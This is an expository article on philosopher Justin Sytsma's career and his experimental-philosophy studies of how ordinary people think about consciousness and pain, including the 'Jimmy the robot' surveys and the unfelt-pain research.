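# Justin Sytsma: career and work in experimental philosophy

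## From Pittsburgh to Wellington

Justin Sytsma is a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, who works mainly in experimental philosophy. Philosophers often make claims about what ordinary people mean by a word, or how they think about pain, blame or the mind. Sytsma checks such claims against survey answers and large collections of real text. In an interview for the *Recently Published Book Spotlight* on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Sytsma called this "empirical conceptual analysis". In older conceptual analysis, philosophers work out what a concept covers by imagining cases, usually relying only on their own judgment. Sytsma's most prominent arguments are that people without philosophical training do not group mental states as philosophers do, that they tend to place pain in the body and not in the mind, and that the everyday statement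 "X caused Y" means something close to "X is responsible for Y".

### The field and its terms

Experimental philosophers gather and analyse their own empirical data to test claims made in philosophical argument. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experimental Philosophy*, call them producers of science, and call the many other philosophers who read scientific literature and change their minds because of it consumers. Experimental philosophy, or x-phi, began in its present form in the early 2000s, so Sytsma's career covers most of its history. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, listed fewer than 100 papers under experimental philosophy in 2007 and more than 3,400 by January 2025.

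The most common tool in experimental philosophy is the vignette study, in which participants read a short story and answer questions about it, usually on a rating scale. In an early example from 2006, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues tested philosophers' claim that most people start out as incompatibilists, meaning that they think nobody could act freely in a world where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. They asked 86 people to imagine a universe that restarts over and over from the same initial conditions, and in which a woman named Jill steals the same necklace at the same moment each time. About two-thirds (66%) said that Jill acted of her own free will, though later replications found a notably lower figure.

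Every participant in that study read the same text, so the researchers could count the answers but could not say what produced them. Identifying the cause requires at least two versions and random assignment. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) randomly assigned 41 participants to one of two questions about a universe of this kind. One group read about a man named Bill who burns down the family home with his wife and children inside, and was asked whether Bill was fully morally responsible. The other group was asked, in general terms, whether anyone in such a universe could be. In the general version 86% said no, compared with 28% in Bill's case. Because assignment was random, the difference in wording probably caused the gap, although 41 people is a small sample by the field's present standards. Even so, the two studies together make it hard to report a single folk conception of free will,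 that is, one way in which people without philosophical training understand it.

Corpus analysis studies how people use words in large collections of naturally produced text, so researchers don't have to ask them questions. Sometimes it involves little more than counting. Nat Hansen and two colleagues took 500 occurrences of "know" and its other forms from the Corpus of Contemporary American English and sorted them by hand. The most common use was the filler "you know", at 32.8%. Knowing *that* something is the case, which is what theories of knowledge are mostly about, accounted for 22.6%.

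More elaborate methods place each word in a mathematical space according to the contexts in which it occurs, so words used in similar contexts lie close together even if they rarely appear side by side. In a model that Sytsma and three colleagues built from the same corpus in 2019, the nearest neighbour of "physician" was "doctor", with a similarity of 0.83 on a scale that in practice runs from 0 to 1. Sytsma told the Blog of the APA that such data appeal to them because no researcher prompted the language, which makes the data a check on the distortions that a questionnaire can introduce. But a corpus only records how people talk or write, so any conclusion about their concepts needs further argument.

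Sytsma's own research began with phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental states, which philosophers usually think seeing red and feeling pain have in common. His 2016 chapter "Attributions of Consciousness", summarized on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, gives the standard definition. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if and only if it has phenomenal qualities, and a creature is phenomenally conscious if and only if it has such states. Stock examples of phenomenal qualities are the redness of a tomato as one looks at it and the hurt of a stubbed toe. Many philosophers think it is obvious to anyone who attends to their own experience that such qualities exist.

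### Pittsburgh

According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Graduate Students* page, Sytsma earned a bachelor's degree in neuroscience at the University of Minnesota in 2000 and another in computer science, with a dual major in philosophy, in 2003. They also hold a master's degree in philosophy from Pittsburgh and wrote their doctoral dissertation in its Department of History and Philosophy of Science.

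The department studies the sciences, past and present. One of Sytsma's fellow students was writing on William Harvey's use of purposes in explanation, another on the philosophical foundations of the Unruh effect in physics, and another on explanation in cognitive neuroscience, including the use of brain scans to locate mental functions. Some did empirical work. One was using the department's laboratory to replicate Coulomb's torsion balance, an eighteenth-century instrument for measuring electric force, and another had moved from the theory of explanatory inference to the experimental psychology of reasoning.

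A thesis on consciousness fitted in because Sytsma approached consciousness as the supposed object of a science. Researchers had been trying to build a new science of consciousness for about twenty years. A philosopher of science can ask, as with any young field, what exactly it is trying to explain, what reason there is to think that thing exists, and whether the research is likely to succeed. Sytsma planned his thesis around almost exactly these questions and left the consequences for philosophy of mind to the end.

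In 2009 Sytsma won funding for the project, a Mellon/ACLS Dissertation Completion Fellowship from the American Council of Learned Societies. The ACLS fellowship record shows that Sytsma had by then settled on both the title, *Phenomenal Consciousness as Scientific Phenomenon?*, and the conclusion. In the dissertation, subtitled *A Critical Investigation of the New Science of Consciousness* (2010), Sytsma argued that science has not explained phenomenal consciousness because there is no such phenomenon. Sytsma submitted the dissertation on 13 July 2010 and defended it on 5 August, and the university approved it on 1 October.

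Edouard Machery, a philosopher of psychology, and Kenneth Schaffner, a philosopher of biology and medicine, co-chaired Sytsma's dissertation committee. Its other members were the logician Anil Gupta, the philosopher of science Peter Machamer, and Jesse Prinz, who writes on emotion and consciousness. In 2008 Prinz had published an essay comparing experimental philosophy with "empirical philosophy", which draws on other people's findings. Sytsma was doing both at this time. His dissertation examined what consciousness researchers had written, and "Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience", a paper with Machery, compared philosophers' conception of experience with that of non-philosophers.

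Machery had also led one of the studies that helped start x-phi, and it gave Sytsma a second early topic. In 2004 Machery and colleagues told participants at Rutgers and the University of Hong Kong a story in which the logician Gödel stole a famous theorem from a man called Schmidt. They then asked whom a speaker means by "Gödel" if the speaker has heard only that Gödel discovered the theorem. Of the 31 Westerners, 56.5% chose the thief, compared with 31.5% of the 41 East Asians. The result suggested that judgments about what a name refers to vary between cultures, but critics replied that the question was ambiguous. Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood, another student in the department, wrote an article on these experiments, which the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted while both were still at Pittsburgh. In 2015 they and two colleagues found the cultural difference again with a clearer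 version of the question. Replications with the original wording have had mixed results.

Sytsma had published a good deal for a graduate student. The University of Pittsburgh listed one article published in *Philosophy of Science*, four more on the way, and a book on experimental philosophy in progress for Broadview Press. Sytsma had also won the William James Prize at the annual conference of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology in 2008 and 2009, the first person to win it two years in a row.

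### East Tennessee State University

Sytsma went from Pittsburgh to East Tennessee State University as an assistant professor in the department of philosophy. An undated University of Pittsburgh notice announced the appointment but gave no starting date. East Tennessee State's research repository lists Sytsma and Machery's *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions*, a short reply to a critic of their work on consciousness, with a publication date of 1 June 2012. This connects Sytsma with the university at about that time but does not show when the post began or ended. Sytsma was in New Zealand by November 2015.

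### Wellington

The author note in Sytsma and Livengood's textbook *The Theory and Practice of Experimental Philosophy*, which Broadview published in November 2015, lists Sytsma as a Senior Lecturer in Wellington's Philosophy Programme. In New Zealand, that rank is below associate professor. *A Companion to Experimental Philosophy*, a 621-page collection of 42 essays edited by Sytsma and Buckwalter, came out in April 2016. By November 2018 Sytsma was an Associate Professor, the last rank that a dated source confirms. Sytsma was still at Wellington in 2026. The encyclopedia entry from April that year gives their university address, and in June PhilPeople listed them, without a rank, among the regular faculty of the School of History, Philosophy, Political Science and International Relations.

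The same profile lists Sytsma's areas of interest as philosophy of mind, philosophy of cognitive science and general philosophy of science, but their publications range more widely. Work from the Wellington years includes computer simulations of how groups solve coordination problems, a cross-cultural study of reflective thinking and belief in God, and a corpus analysis bearing on an old disagreement between the Oxford philosophers Gilbert Ryle and J. L. Austin over the everyday use of "voluntary". Nearly all of this is joint work. Sytsma has said they find philosophy most enjoyable and most fruitful when a team develops an account together and then works out how to test it.

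When a reader of the 2018 interview asked whether experimental philosophy could be part of an undergraduate philosophy of science course, Sytsma answered that they use some experimental work in every class they teach. Their chapter in a 2024 graduate textbook takes beginners through a vignette study, from the first question to the statistics.

Sytsma has supervised research both close to their own work and further from it. Victoria University of Wellington's *Postgraduate students*, an undated list now some years old, names them as supervisor of two doctoral candidates and two master's students. Melissa Snater was writing a doctorate on injustice and determinism, with Sytsma as sole supervisor. Eyyuphan Ozdemir, whose second supervisor was Eugen Fischer of the University of East Anglia, was writing one on "epistemic gap" arguments, which reason from a gap between physical knowledge and knowledge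 of experience to the conclusion that experience is not physical. Wellington awarded Ozdemir the degree in January 2022 for a more experimental thesis under a new title, *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses* (Ozdemir 2022), which argued that the intuitions on which such arguments rely are not widespread. The thesis is clearly indebted to Sytsma's dissertation, and Sytsma and Ozdemir were already running cross-cultural studies on the question together by 2018.

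Experimental philosophy is a recognised but not dominant field at Wellington. Victoria University of Wellington's *Philosophy staff research interests* lists it under its own heading, with active research on conceptions of pain and consciousness, causal attributions (ordinary statements of the form "X caused Y"), happiness and wellbeing, the philosophical temperament, and the demographic makeup of philosophy. The first few of these topics closely match Sytsma's publications. Under metaphysics, the university names Sytsma again, with Cei Maslen, for work on the nature of causation. The university's *Philosophy* page lists logic, ethics, metaphysics, aesthetics and philosophy of biology as the programme's particular strengths, but not experimental philosophy.

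Most of Sytsma's longest-standing collaborators work outside Wellington. Machery, at Pittsburgh, is Sytsma's main collaborator on consciousness and, Sytsma says, the person to whom the 2015 textbook owes most. Kevin Reuter, now at the University of Gothenburg, co-wrote most of Sytsma's papers on pain. Livengood went on to the University of Illinois and has written with Sytsma since they were students, mainly on causation and the methods of experimental philosophy.

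## Do ordinary people share the philosophers' idea of consciousness?

Philosophers who believe in phenomenal consciousness rarely argue that it exists, because they take it to be obvious. Daniel Stoljar opened a 2006 book on the subject by taking the "phenomenological obviousness" of conscious experience for granted, then added that it is philosophically puzzling and that scientists know nothing about it. David Chalmers, who coined the term "hard problem" for the question of how brain activity produces felt experience, wrote that we know nothing more intimately than conscious experience. Sytsma's work on consciousness begins by doubting that phenomenal consciousness is obvious.

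### From obviousness to surveys

In his dissertation, Sytsma asked why research on phenomenal consciousness has taught science so little if the phenomenon is evident to everybody. Many researchers conclude that it must be exceptionally hard to explain. Sytsma denied that it exists. He argued that the things people do find obvious in their experience have not resisted scientific explanation, but that a theoretical construct added by philosophers and some scientists has. In his view, the scientific evidence gives no reason to accept that construct.

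Sytsma's argument in *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness* (2009) depends on separating what is obvious from what theorists have added. He accepts that potato chips taste salty and that wet dogs smell. Believers in phenomenal consciousness also claim that the saltiness and the smell are qualities of mental states, not of chips or dogs. For phenomenal consciousness to be obvious, a person would have to be able to tell this just from tasting and smelling.

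Philosophers cannot settle the matter by examining their own experience, since their training may have shaped what they find. People without that training taste and smell the same things, so if experience alone reveals that seeing red and feeling pain belong together, they should group them together too, even without a word for the group. Sytsma therefore thinks a survey can bear on whether phenomenal consciousness exists. But a survey can only remove one reason for believing in it. Specialists sometimes discover real things that nobody else had noticed, and Sytsma's 2009 article leaves aside other arguments for phenomenal consciousness.

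### Jimmy the robot

The first evidence went against Sytsma's view. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 1,200 people to compare pairs of beings, such as whether a frog or a fetus is more capable of feeling hunger. The answers formed two clusters, one for feelings such as pain and fear and one for capacities such as planning and memory, which is close to how philosophers divide the mind. A year later Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked how natural it sounds to ascribe various states to a company. Reuter reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1 out of 7, while "Acme Corporation feels regret" scored 2.8. Knobe and Prinz took this as a sign that ordinary people do have the philosophers' concept.

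Sytsma and Machery objected that a corporation is a bad test case. It has no body of its own, so it cannot smile or grimace, and people may deny that it feels anything for that reason. Neither study had asked about seeing colours. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (preprint 2009; *Philosophical Studies*, 2010), Sytsma and Machery compared colour and pain, using a simple robot called Jimmy. The picture they chose for Jimmy resembled Shakey, a research robot of the 1960s, and looked nothing like a person.

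Philosophers and people without philosophical training took part online. They read about either Jimmy, the robot, or an ordinary man doing the same thing. In half of the stories, the robot or the man moved a red box, and participants were asked whether he "saw red". In the other half, he got an electric shock, and they were asked whether he "felt pain". They answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

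Philosophers ascribed both states to the man and neither to the robot, Jimmy. The other participants treated the two states differently in Jimmy's case, giving an average of 5.15 for seeing red and 2.54 for feeling pain. Reuter gives the philosophers' average for Jimmy's seeing red as 3.48, half a point below "not sure", so they were more doubtful than opposed. Sytsma and Machery reasoned that people who saw something obvious in common between seeing red and feeling pain would have treated them alike, as the philosophers did. They inferred that ordinary people conceive of these states differently from philosophers.

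This inference assumes that anyone with the philosophers' concept would attribute both states to a robot or neither, which seems too strong. Someone could believe that seeing red and feeling pain are both felt states, but that Jimmy's builders had equipped it for only one of them. Blind people can feel pain, and a few people with good eyesight never feel it.

### Valence, and what replaced it

Sytsma and Machery also studied how ordinary people sort mental states, if not as philosophers do. In two further studies, they asked about emotions and smells. People tended to deny that the robot Jimmy felt anger, and they were more willing to say that a robot could smell something neutral than that it could smell vomit or bananas. Vomit smells disgusting and bananas smell nice, whereas seeing a red box is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Sytsma and Machery therefore proposed that people sort mental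 states by valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and don't attribute states with valence to robots.

Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan tested whether valence affects which mental states people ascribe to a simple robot, in two experiments on smells and felt emotions. They found that valence made no difference and that people's answers depended on what they assumed about the robot's functions. If Buckwalter and Phelan are right, the Jimmy studies show what people believe about robots but reveal little about how they classify mental states. The objection therefore challenges the studies' main conclusion as well as the valence explanation.

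In *Revisiting the Valence Account*, Sytsma (2013) presented new evidence and gave up the valence explanation too, but kept the main conclusion. The new explanation, the naive account, is that people think of both colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind, with colours on the surfaces of objects and pains in parts of the body. People think Jimmy can see red because there is red in the room, but they doubt that there is any pain there for Jimmy to feel. On this account, people can make these judgements without thinking about qualities of mental states.

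The naive account's claim about pain has its own literature, and the evidence for its claim about colour is mixed. Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols told participants about a human who calls a ripe tomato red and an alien who calls it green, and asked who was right. Only 47% said that one was right and the other wrong, the answer expected from people who think colour is a property of the tomato itself. Pendaran Roberts and colleagues criticised the method and ran their own study, in which 72.3% gave that kind of answer. Zed Adams and Nat Hansen think both results depend too much on tomatoes, and suggest asking about rainbows and mirrors as well. The naive account may well describe how most people think about the colour of a box, but probably not how everyone does.

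### Is a robot a fair test?

Anthony Peressini had a more basic worry about robots. To make sense of asking whether a robot sees red, people may first have to think of it as something that has experiences, and perhaps they don't. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, therefore separated people's ideas about who or what can have experiences from their ideas about the experiences themselves. Peressini took a position between the two sides based on the results, concluding that ordinary people do have an idea of felt qualities, but not the philosophers' idea, because they take these qualities to be physical. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, replied that the new data do not undermine the original conclusion. The two agree that the folk conception differs from the standard philosophical one, but disagree about whether ordinary people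 have any concept of phenomenality.

One way to test the worry is to make the robot seem more like something that has experiences. Sytsma and Machery did this in "The Two Sources of Moral Standing", a 2012 paper on what makes a being matter morally for its own sake. In one version of the story, Jimmy had a monitor that showed a face with changing expressions. Sytsma reports in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that people still tended to say that Jimmy saw blue but did not feel pain.

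Another way is to do without the robot, as Sytsma and Melissa Snater did. They asked people to imagine that scientists had scanned them and built an exact physical duplicate, brain included. Participants thought the duplicate could see colours. Their average rating for whether it would feel pain when injured was 4.25 on a seven-point scale. This matters for Buckwalter and Phelan's objection because an exact copy of a human body has all the physical equipment for pain. But as Reuter points out, Sytsma and Snater asked no comparison questions about the duplicate's physical features, so some participants may have doubted that the copy would work properly.

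### Quick answers and considered ones

Brian Talbot accepted the survey results but argued that they did not matter, because participants had answered quickly and automatically, and only considered judgments could count as evidence against the hard problem. Sytsma and Machery responded in 2012 with three new studies, which Sytsma later described in the robots chapter.

All three studies used a revised story in which the box was blue, because a few earlier participants had taken "sees red" to mean "gets angry". In the first, participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Most said that the robot, Jimmy, saw blue, and their test scores did not correlate with their answers about him. In the second, participants did the puzzles first, to make them more reflective. Most of those who solved at least one puzzle again said that Jimmy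 saw blue. In the third, participants read the story from a very poor printout, because psychologists had found that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully. Most still said that Jimmy saw blue.

This is a reasonable answer to Talbot. The three studies show that the surprising half of the original result holds even with some reflection. But all three covered only seeing, and solving one puzzle out of three is a weak test of reflectiveness. Answering a questionnaire for a few minutes is also very different from the sustained attention to one's own experience that philosophers usually have in mind.

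### Seeing or just detecting

The most common objection to the Jimmy studies is that "see red" is ambiguous. It can mean having a visual experience of redness, or picking out red things by their colour, which a machine with a camera can do. Critics including Bryce Huebner, Peressini and Chalmers suggest that ordinary people understood the question in the second sense and philosophers in the first. In that case, both groups could have the same concept of phenomenal consciousness and still give different answers.

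Sytsma and Machery first replied that the answers formed a single cluster. If people recognised both meanings, some would probably answer yes and others no, producing two peaks in the ratings. They also noted that non-philosophers who said no, unlike philosophers, did not cite a lack of experience as their reason. The first point is weak because the ratings would also have a single peak if nearly everyone had settled on the detecting sense, as the critics propose.

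Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Nichols tested the objection. They suspected that participants had said "saw" because they had no other way to credit the robot with what it did. So they let people tick as many statements as seemed right, including that Jimmy "detected green", "saw green" and "located the green box". Only 7 of 25 people (28%) ticked "saw green" for the robot, compared with 16 of 28 (57%) for a human called Timmy.

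Sytsma noticed that the human figures were strange. Timmy is an ordinary person who picks out a green box without trouble, yet almost half of the participants did not tick that he saw green, and exactly half did not tick that he detected it. Something about the list seemed to be putting people off. Sytsma changed it step by step over four studies, all of them with people who had little or no training in philosophy:

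- With almost the same list and 90 participants, 42% ticked that Jimmy saw blue.
- With "saw the blue box" in place of "saw blue", to match the other statements, slightly more than half of those who read about Jimmy ticked it (100 participants in all).
- With "saw" at the top of the list, the majority grew (85 participants).
- With "detected" gone from the list, which was Nichols's suggestion, clearly more than half ticked "saw" (127 participants).

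The last study had the clearest result, but it left out "detected", the word that most plainly expresses detection without experience. The third study is better evidence because it included that word. Most people still ticked "saw", and the numbers for the two words did not differ significantly, so people were probably not choosing "saw" for want of a better word. Sytsma even suggests that people treat "see" and "detect" as synonyms in this setting. A critic could agree and still insist that people have a second, richer sense of "see" that the story about boxes did not bring to mind.

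### "Experience", in surveys and in ordinary English

Critics had predicted that the difference between red and pain would disappear if the question used a richer word, "experience", instead of "see". Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) tried this wording in *No Problem*, which extended the Jimmy study across cultures. People still tended to say that the robot experienced red but not pain, and the average for "experience red" did not differ significantly from that for "see red".

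Sytsma and Ozdemir's study addressed what Chalmers calls the meta-problem, which is to explain why we think consciousness poses a hard problem. They doubt that the "we" includes most people. The result surprised Chalmers, who conceded that "experience red" and "see red" are closer in meaning than expected. But Chalmers replied that most words in this area have several meanings, so people can have the concept even if no single word reliably expresses it. Chalmers also pointed out that the meta-problem arises for pain alone, whether or not people group pain with colour. Díaz's *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021) offers evidence on this point, since 81% of participants agreed that activity in a particular part of the brain fully explains feelings of pain. Ozdemir later asked in their thesis why anyone should believe in phenomenal consciousness when so few people have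 the intuitions that support it.

Sytsma and Eugen Fischer then studied the word "experience", which philosophers of mind often treat as the everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. In *'Experience', Ordinary and Philosophical*, they checked this with a corpus analysis. They drew 100 random uses of "experience" and 100 of "experiences" from each of three sources: the non-academic part of the Corpus of Contemporary American English, its academic part, and ten leading philosophy journals. Each sorted all the uses independently, and they agreed on the main category 93.1% of the time. The table gives the share of uses in which the word was a noun for something mental.

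| Source | "experience" | "experiences" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academic English | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Academic English | 13% | 5.2% |
| Philosophy journals | 35% | 75.3% |
| Philosophy of mind articles only | 65.5% | 86.0% |

In non-academic English, "experience" usually meant knowledge and skill, or the source of them ("work a couple years to get experience"), or an event that someone lived through. The plural "experiences" nearly always referred to events. Only five non-academic uses referred to something mental, and even these came from sources such as an interview with a Johns Hopkins professor and a discussion of a philosopher's work on near-death experiences.

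The figures are so lopsided that a few disputed cases would hardly change them, although the two people who sorted the examples were also the two with a hypothesis to test. The figures make it very hard to maintain that "experience" is the ordinary name for phenomenal consciousness. They also weaken the 2019 study as a reply to the ambiguity objection. Sytsma and Ozdemir used "experience" because critics expected it to bring the phenomenal concept to mind. If the word hardly ever has that meaning outside philosophy, people who have the concept might not have thought of it when they read the question. Sytsma and Fischer see the lack of an everyday word as evidence that there is no everyday concept. They assume, as many of their opponents do, that people will have a word for something so central to their lives. Chalmers's reply in effect rejects that assumption.

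### Dreams and the inner life

According to Wyrwa's *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (2022), the leading interpretation of this research is now that ordinary people do not notice the phenomenal side of consciousness. Studies independent of the Jimmy experiments also support this view. In 2017 Kara Weisman and colleagues had each participant rate a single being, such as a beetle or a robot, on a long list of mental capacities. They found three clusters, where Gray and colleagues had found two. The first included hunger, pain and fear, the second included social feelings such as pride and embarrassment, and the third included seeing, remembering and making choices. Bertram Malle found much the same structure in 2019.

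The most serious evidence against Sytsma's view comes partly from his own collaborators. In studies by Malle, by Ozdemir, and by Sytsma and Snater, people grouped dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with states like pain than they did ordinary seeing. Reuter, who assumes that phenomenal states are real, suggests that people may regard colour experience as a felt state, but only when they are thinking about what goes on inside them, as in a colourful dream, rather than about coloured objects. The Jimmy studies used a story about a robot sorting boxes, which directs attention to the boxes. If Reuter is right, these studies measured how people think about seeing when they are looking outward, while many of the philosophers who call phenomenal consciousness obvious are talking about what people find when they look inward.

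## Is pain in the mind or in the body?

On the naive account, people deny that a simple robot feels pain because they think of pain as something in flesh, and the robot has none. Sytsma tested this with a story about Susan, who loses a hand in an accident, receives a new one and then injures it. The new hand is hard and metallic in one version and soft and bioengineered in the other. Reuter and Sytsma (2018) report in *Unfelt pain* that participants were significantly more likely to say Susan felt pain when the hand was fleshy, although her mind was the same in both versions. But participants may have assumed that only the fleshy hand had working nerves, so Sytsma needed more direct ways to find out where people think pain is.

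Sytsma has done most of that work with the Gothenburg philosopher Kevin Reuter, who began by studying how people talk about pain. In a 2011 corpus analysis of web pages, Reuter found that people tend to say they "have" a pain when it is strong and "feel" a pain when it is mild. He compared this with how people talk about the way things look, sound or smell, and concluded that people distinguish a pain from the appearance of one. In 2014 he and Sytsma published "Hallucinating Pain", written with Dustin Phillips, in a collection that Sytsma edited. In 2018 Sytsma told the Blog of the APA that the research on pain included more than 50 studies.

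### The standard view and its rival

Most philosophers hold that a pain is a conscious mental state and that what makes it a pain is how it feels. In the 2024 textbook chapter *Pain Judgments and T-Tests*, Sytsma breaks this standard view into two claims: anyone who has a pain feels it, and anyone who feels a pain has it. The first claim rules out unfelt pains, and the second rules out hallucinated ones, since a person who seems to be in pain really is. The standard view also implies that pains are in the mind or brain, so the pain of a cut finger is not, strictly speaking, in the finger.

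Defenders of the standard view usually appeal to common sense. Murat Aydede imagines a man with an injured thigh who has taken a perfectly effective painkiller. If pain were a condition of the thigh, the man would still have it, which Aydede finds intuitively wrong. Christopher Hill imagines a wounded soldier who denies being in pain because a fault in his brain's attention system keeps the pain out of consciousness. Hill put the case to some people, who all dismissed it as absurd. Both know that people also say things like "I have a pain in my hand", but they regard this as the weaker part of ordinary thinking about pain.

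Sytsma and Reuter think laypeople mostly conceive of a pain as a quality of a disturbed part of the body, which the person usually perceives but can fail to perceive. This claim is stronger than saying that people use the word "pain" for injuries, because it means people think the quality they notice when a finger hurts is itself in the finger and can stay there while nobody feels it.

A few philosophers, including David Armstrong and William Lycan, hold that pains are mental but can be unconscious. Ordinary people could hold this view too, so showing that they believe in unfelt pains counts against the standard view of common sense but doesn't establish that they think of pains as bodily.

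### One study in detail

The textbook chapter gives the most detail on the third study in Sytsma (2010), *Dennett's Theory of the Folk Theory of Consciousness*. The study tested whether people think an injured person can have a pain without feeling it. Students in two introductory classes read a short vignette about a badly injured patient who is distracted and doesn't notice the pain. They then rated the case on a scale from 1 (the patient was clearly in pain but not feeling it) to 7 (there was clearly no pain), with 4 for "not sure".

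Of the 54 students who answered, Sytsma excluded five with more than minimal training in philosophy or psychology. Among the other 49, 41 (83.7%) chose 1, 2 or 3, and the average was 2.57. A one-sample t-test checks whether an average like this could easily have landed so far from a fixed point, here the midpoint of 4, by luck. It divides the distance from that point by the amount that averages of samples this size tend to vary:

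t = (2.57 − 4) ÷ (1.67 ÷ √49) ≈ −5.99

The 1.67 is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual answers were spread. The average was below the midpoint by about six times the variation expected from chance. If the true average among such students were 4, a sample average this low would occur less than once in seven million tries.

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation of the result. The test doesn't show whether the students, whose average age was 19.6, were typical of anyone else, or why they answered as they did. One possible reason is that the story's wording suggested that the pain continued, since a person can only be distracted *from* something that is there. Sytsma removed the phrase about distraction in a fourth study, and the average rose to 3.02, still significantly below the midpoint. The difference between the two averages was not significant, but the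 studies were so small that they had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect of wording.

### Painkillers and soldiers

*Unfelt pain* was much larger, with 17 studies and more than 1,600 native English speakers, nearly all without philosophical training. Reuter and Sytsma built several of the stories from the philosophers' own examples. In the painkiller story, Sally burns her hand at work and takes a pill. When the doctor presses the hand, Sally says it doesn't hurt. Reuter and Sytsma asked participants whether there was a pain in Sally's injured hand at that moment, even though she didn't feel it. They based one soldier story on George Orwell's account of being shot in the Spanish Civil War and feeling no pain in his broken arm until later.

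The table shows the main results from yes-or-no questions.

| Case or question | Participants | Accepted an unfelt pain |
|---|---|---|
| Patient absorbed in a conversation, film or book | 31 | 90.3% |
| Sally and the painkiller (three wordings) | 67, 88 and 156 | 67.2%, 62.5% and 70.5% |
| Orwell's broken arm | 47 | 83.0% |
| Soldiers who feel nothing until the battle is over | 57 | 70.2% |
| Soldier who dies without ever feeling the wound | 97 | 67.0% |
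| "Is it possible to have a pain that is not felt?" | 64 | 60.9% |

Two-thirds of participants said that Greg, the soldier who dies, had a pain, even though he had no earlier or later feeling of pain. This result answers the reasonable objection that a habit of speech might lead people to assume that a pain continues between two feelings of it. People say "there's that pain again", as if a pain were an object that had been out of sight for a while.

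Direct questions gave less consistent results. When Reuter and Sytsma asked whether all, most, some or no pains are felt, "all" was the most common answer, at 46.1%. They suggested that people had taken this to mean "felt at some point", much as all chefs cook but not all the time. When they asked instead how much of the time a person feels a pain that they have, only 8.5% said all of it. This supports their interpretation, but the new wording may also have biased the answers, since someone with a bad back can say they have had a pain for years and mean only that it keeps returning. When another study asked whether a person can have a pain that they don't feel "for a period of time", 92.2% said yes, compared with 60.9% when the question left those words out.

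Most people seem to allow unfelt pains, but the size of the majority depends a good deal on the question asked. The minority is also large. Reuter told the University of Zurich that 30 to 40% of respondents think a painkiller removes the pain itself, and he planned further studies to find out why people differ.

### Hallucinations and a pain in the wrong place

In "Hallucinating Pain", Reuter, Phillips and Sytsma tested the claim that nobody can hallucinate a pain. Almost two-thirds of participants in one study thought that people can. In another, more than 80% accepted that a person can be wrong about how strong a pain is, and more than 70% accepted the same about where it is.

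*Where Is Your Pain?* (Kim, Poth and colleagues, 2016), which Reuter and Sytsma co-wrote, tested the claim about location using referred pain, which people feel in one part of the body when the trouble is in another. In its example, Jack has a dull pain in his left arm, but his doctor finds that the arm is fine and his liver is infected. The researchers asked 190 Americans and 196 South Koreans where the pain was. They chose South Korea because they expected any effect of culture on ideas about pain to show up there. For example, Koreans tend to explain behaviour less by a person's mental states than Americans do, and psychiatrists recognise a Korean syndrome, *hwa-byung*, in which suppressed anger appears as pain in the chest.

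The two groups gave similar answers. Among the Americans, 77.4% said Jack's pain was somewhere in his body and 4.2% said it was in his mind. Among the Koreans, 81.6% said body and 5.6% said mind. A second study had similar results when people rated each location separately and could accept both a bodily and a mental one.

These are the most lopsided results in the programme, though the wording probably helped. In English, telling someone that a pain is in their mind usually means that it isn't real, and few people would say that of a man with a liver infection. The answers are also awkward for the bodily view, because the Americans were only slightly more likely to choose the liver than the arm, even though nothing was wrong with the arm. People who chose the arm were going by where Jack felt the pain, and some of them explained that he was the authority on it. Kim and colleagues concluded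 that there may be more than one bodily conception. But a conception on which a pain's location depends on how it feels is already partway to the standard view.

### How the experts came to differ

Scientists who study pain mostly agree with the philosophers. In 1979 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defined pain as an unpleasant "sensory and emotional experience", with a note that it is always a psychological state. Goldberg, Reuter and Sytsma (2022), in *The History of the Concept of Pain*, argue that this idea is fairly recent. They say that for long stretches of the history of Western medicine, doctors described pains as qualities of the body, much as laypeople do today. On their account, the medical view changed as doctors acquired new diagnostic tools, while the lay view stayed roughly the same.

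Goldberg and colleagues conclude that the IASP should either admit that its definition is partly a stipulation or widen it to cover bodily as well as experiential conceptions of pain. The first proposal is easier to accept. Scientists often give an everyday word a narrower meaning for good reasons, and a definition based on experience is clearly useful in the clinic, where many patients with chronic pain have no visible injury.

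### Cases that pull the other way

Tim Salomons and colleagues, a group of psychologists and philosophers, suspected that the bodily answers came from the choice of stories. In *Is Pain “All in your Mind”?* (Salomons, Harrison et al., 2021), they first repeated four of Sytsma's cases and largely got his results. They then wrote eight new stories in which injury and feeling do not match, in ways his cases had not covered. The average answers to all eight were on the mental side, from 5.04 to 6.41 on a scale where 7 was the most mental answer.

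In one story, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and the patient reports pain, although nothing changes in the rest of the body. People tended to agree that the patient had pain. In another, an ice skater named Maya badly injures her wrist but says it never hurt, and people tended to deny that she had pain from the injury. The strongest result came from a story about conjoined twins, Adam and Zed, who kick a rock with a shared leg. Adam says it hurts and Zed says it doesn't, and people firmly rejected the statement that Zed had pain. If pain is a quality of the leg, they should have accepted it, because the leg is as much Zed's as Adam's.

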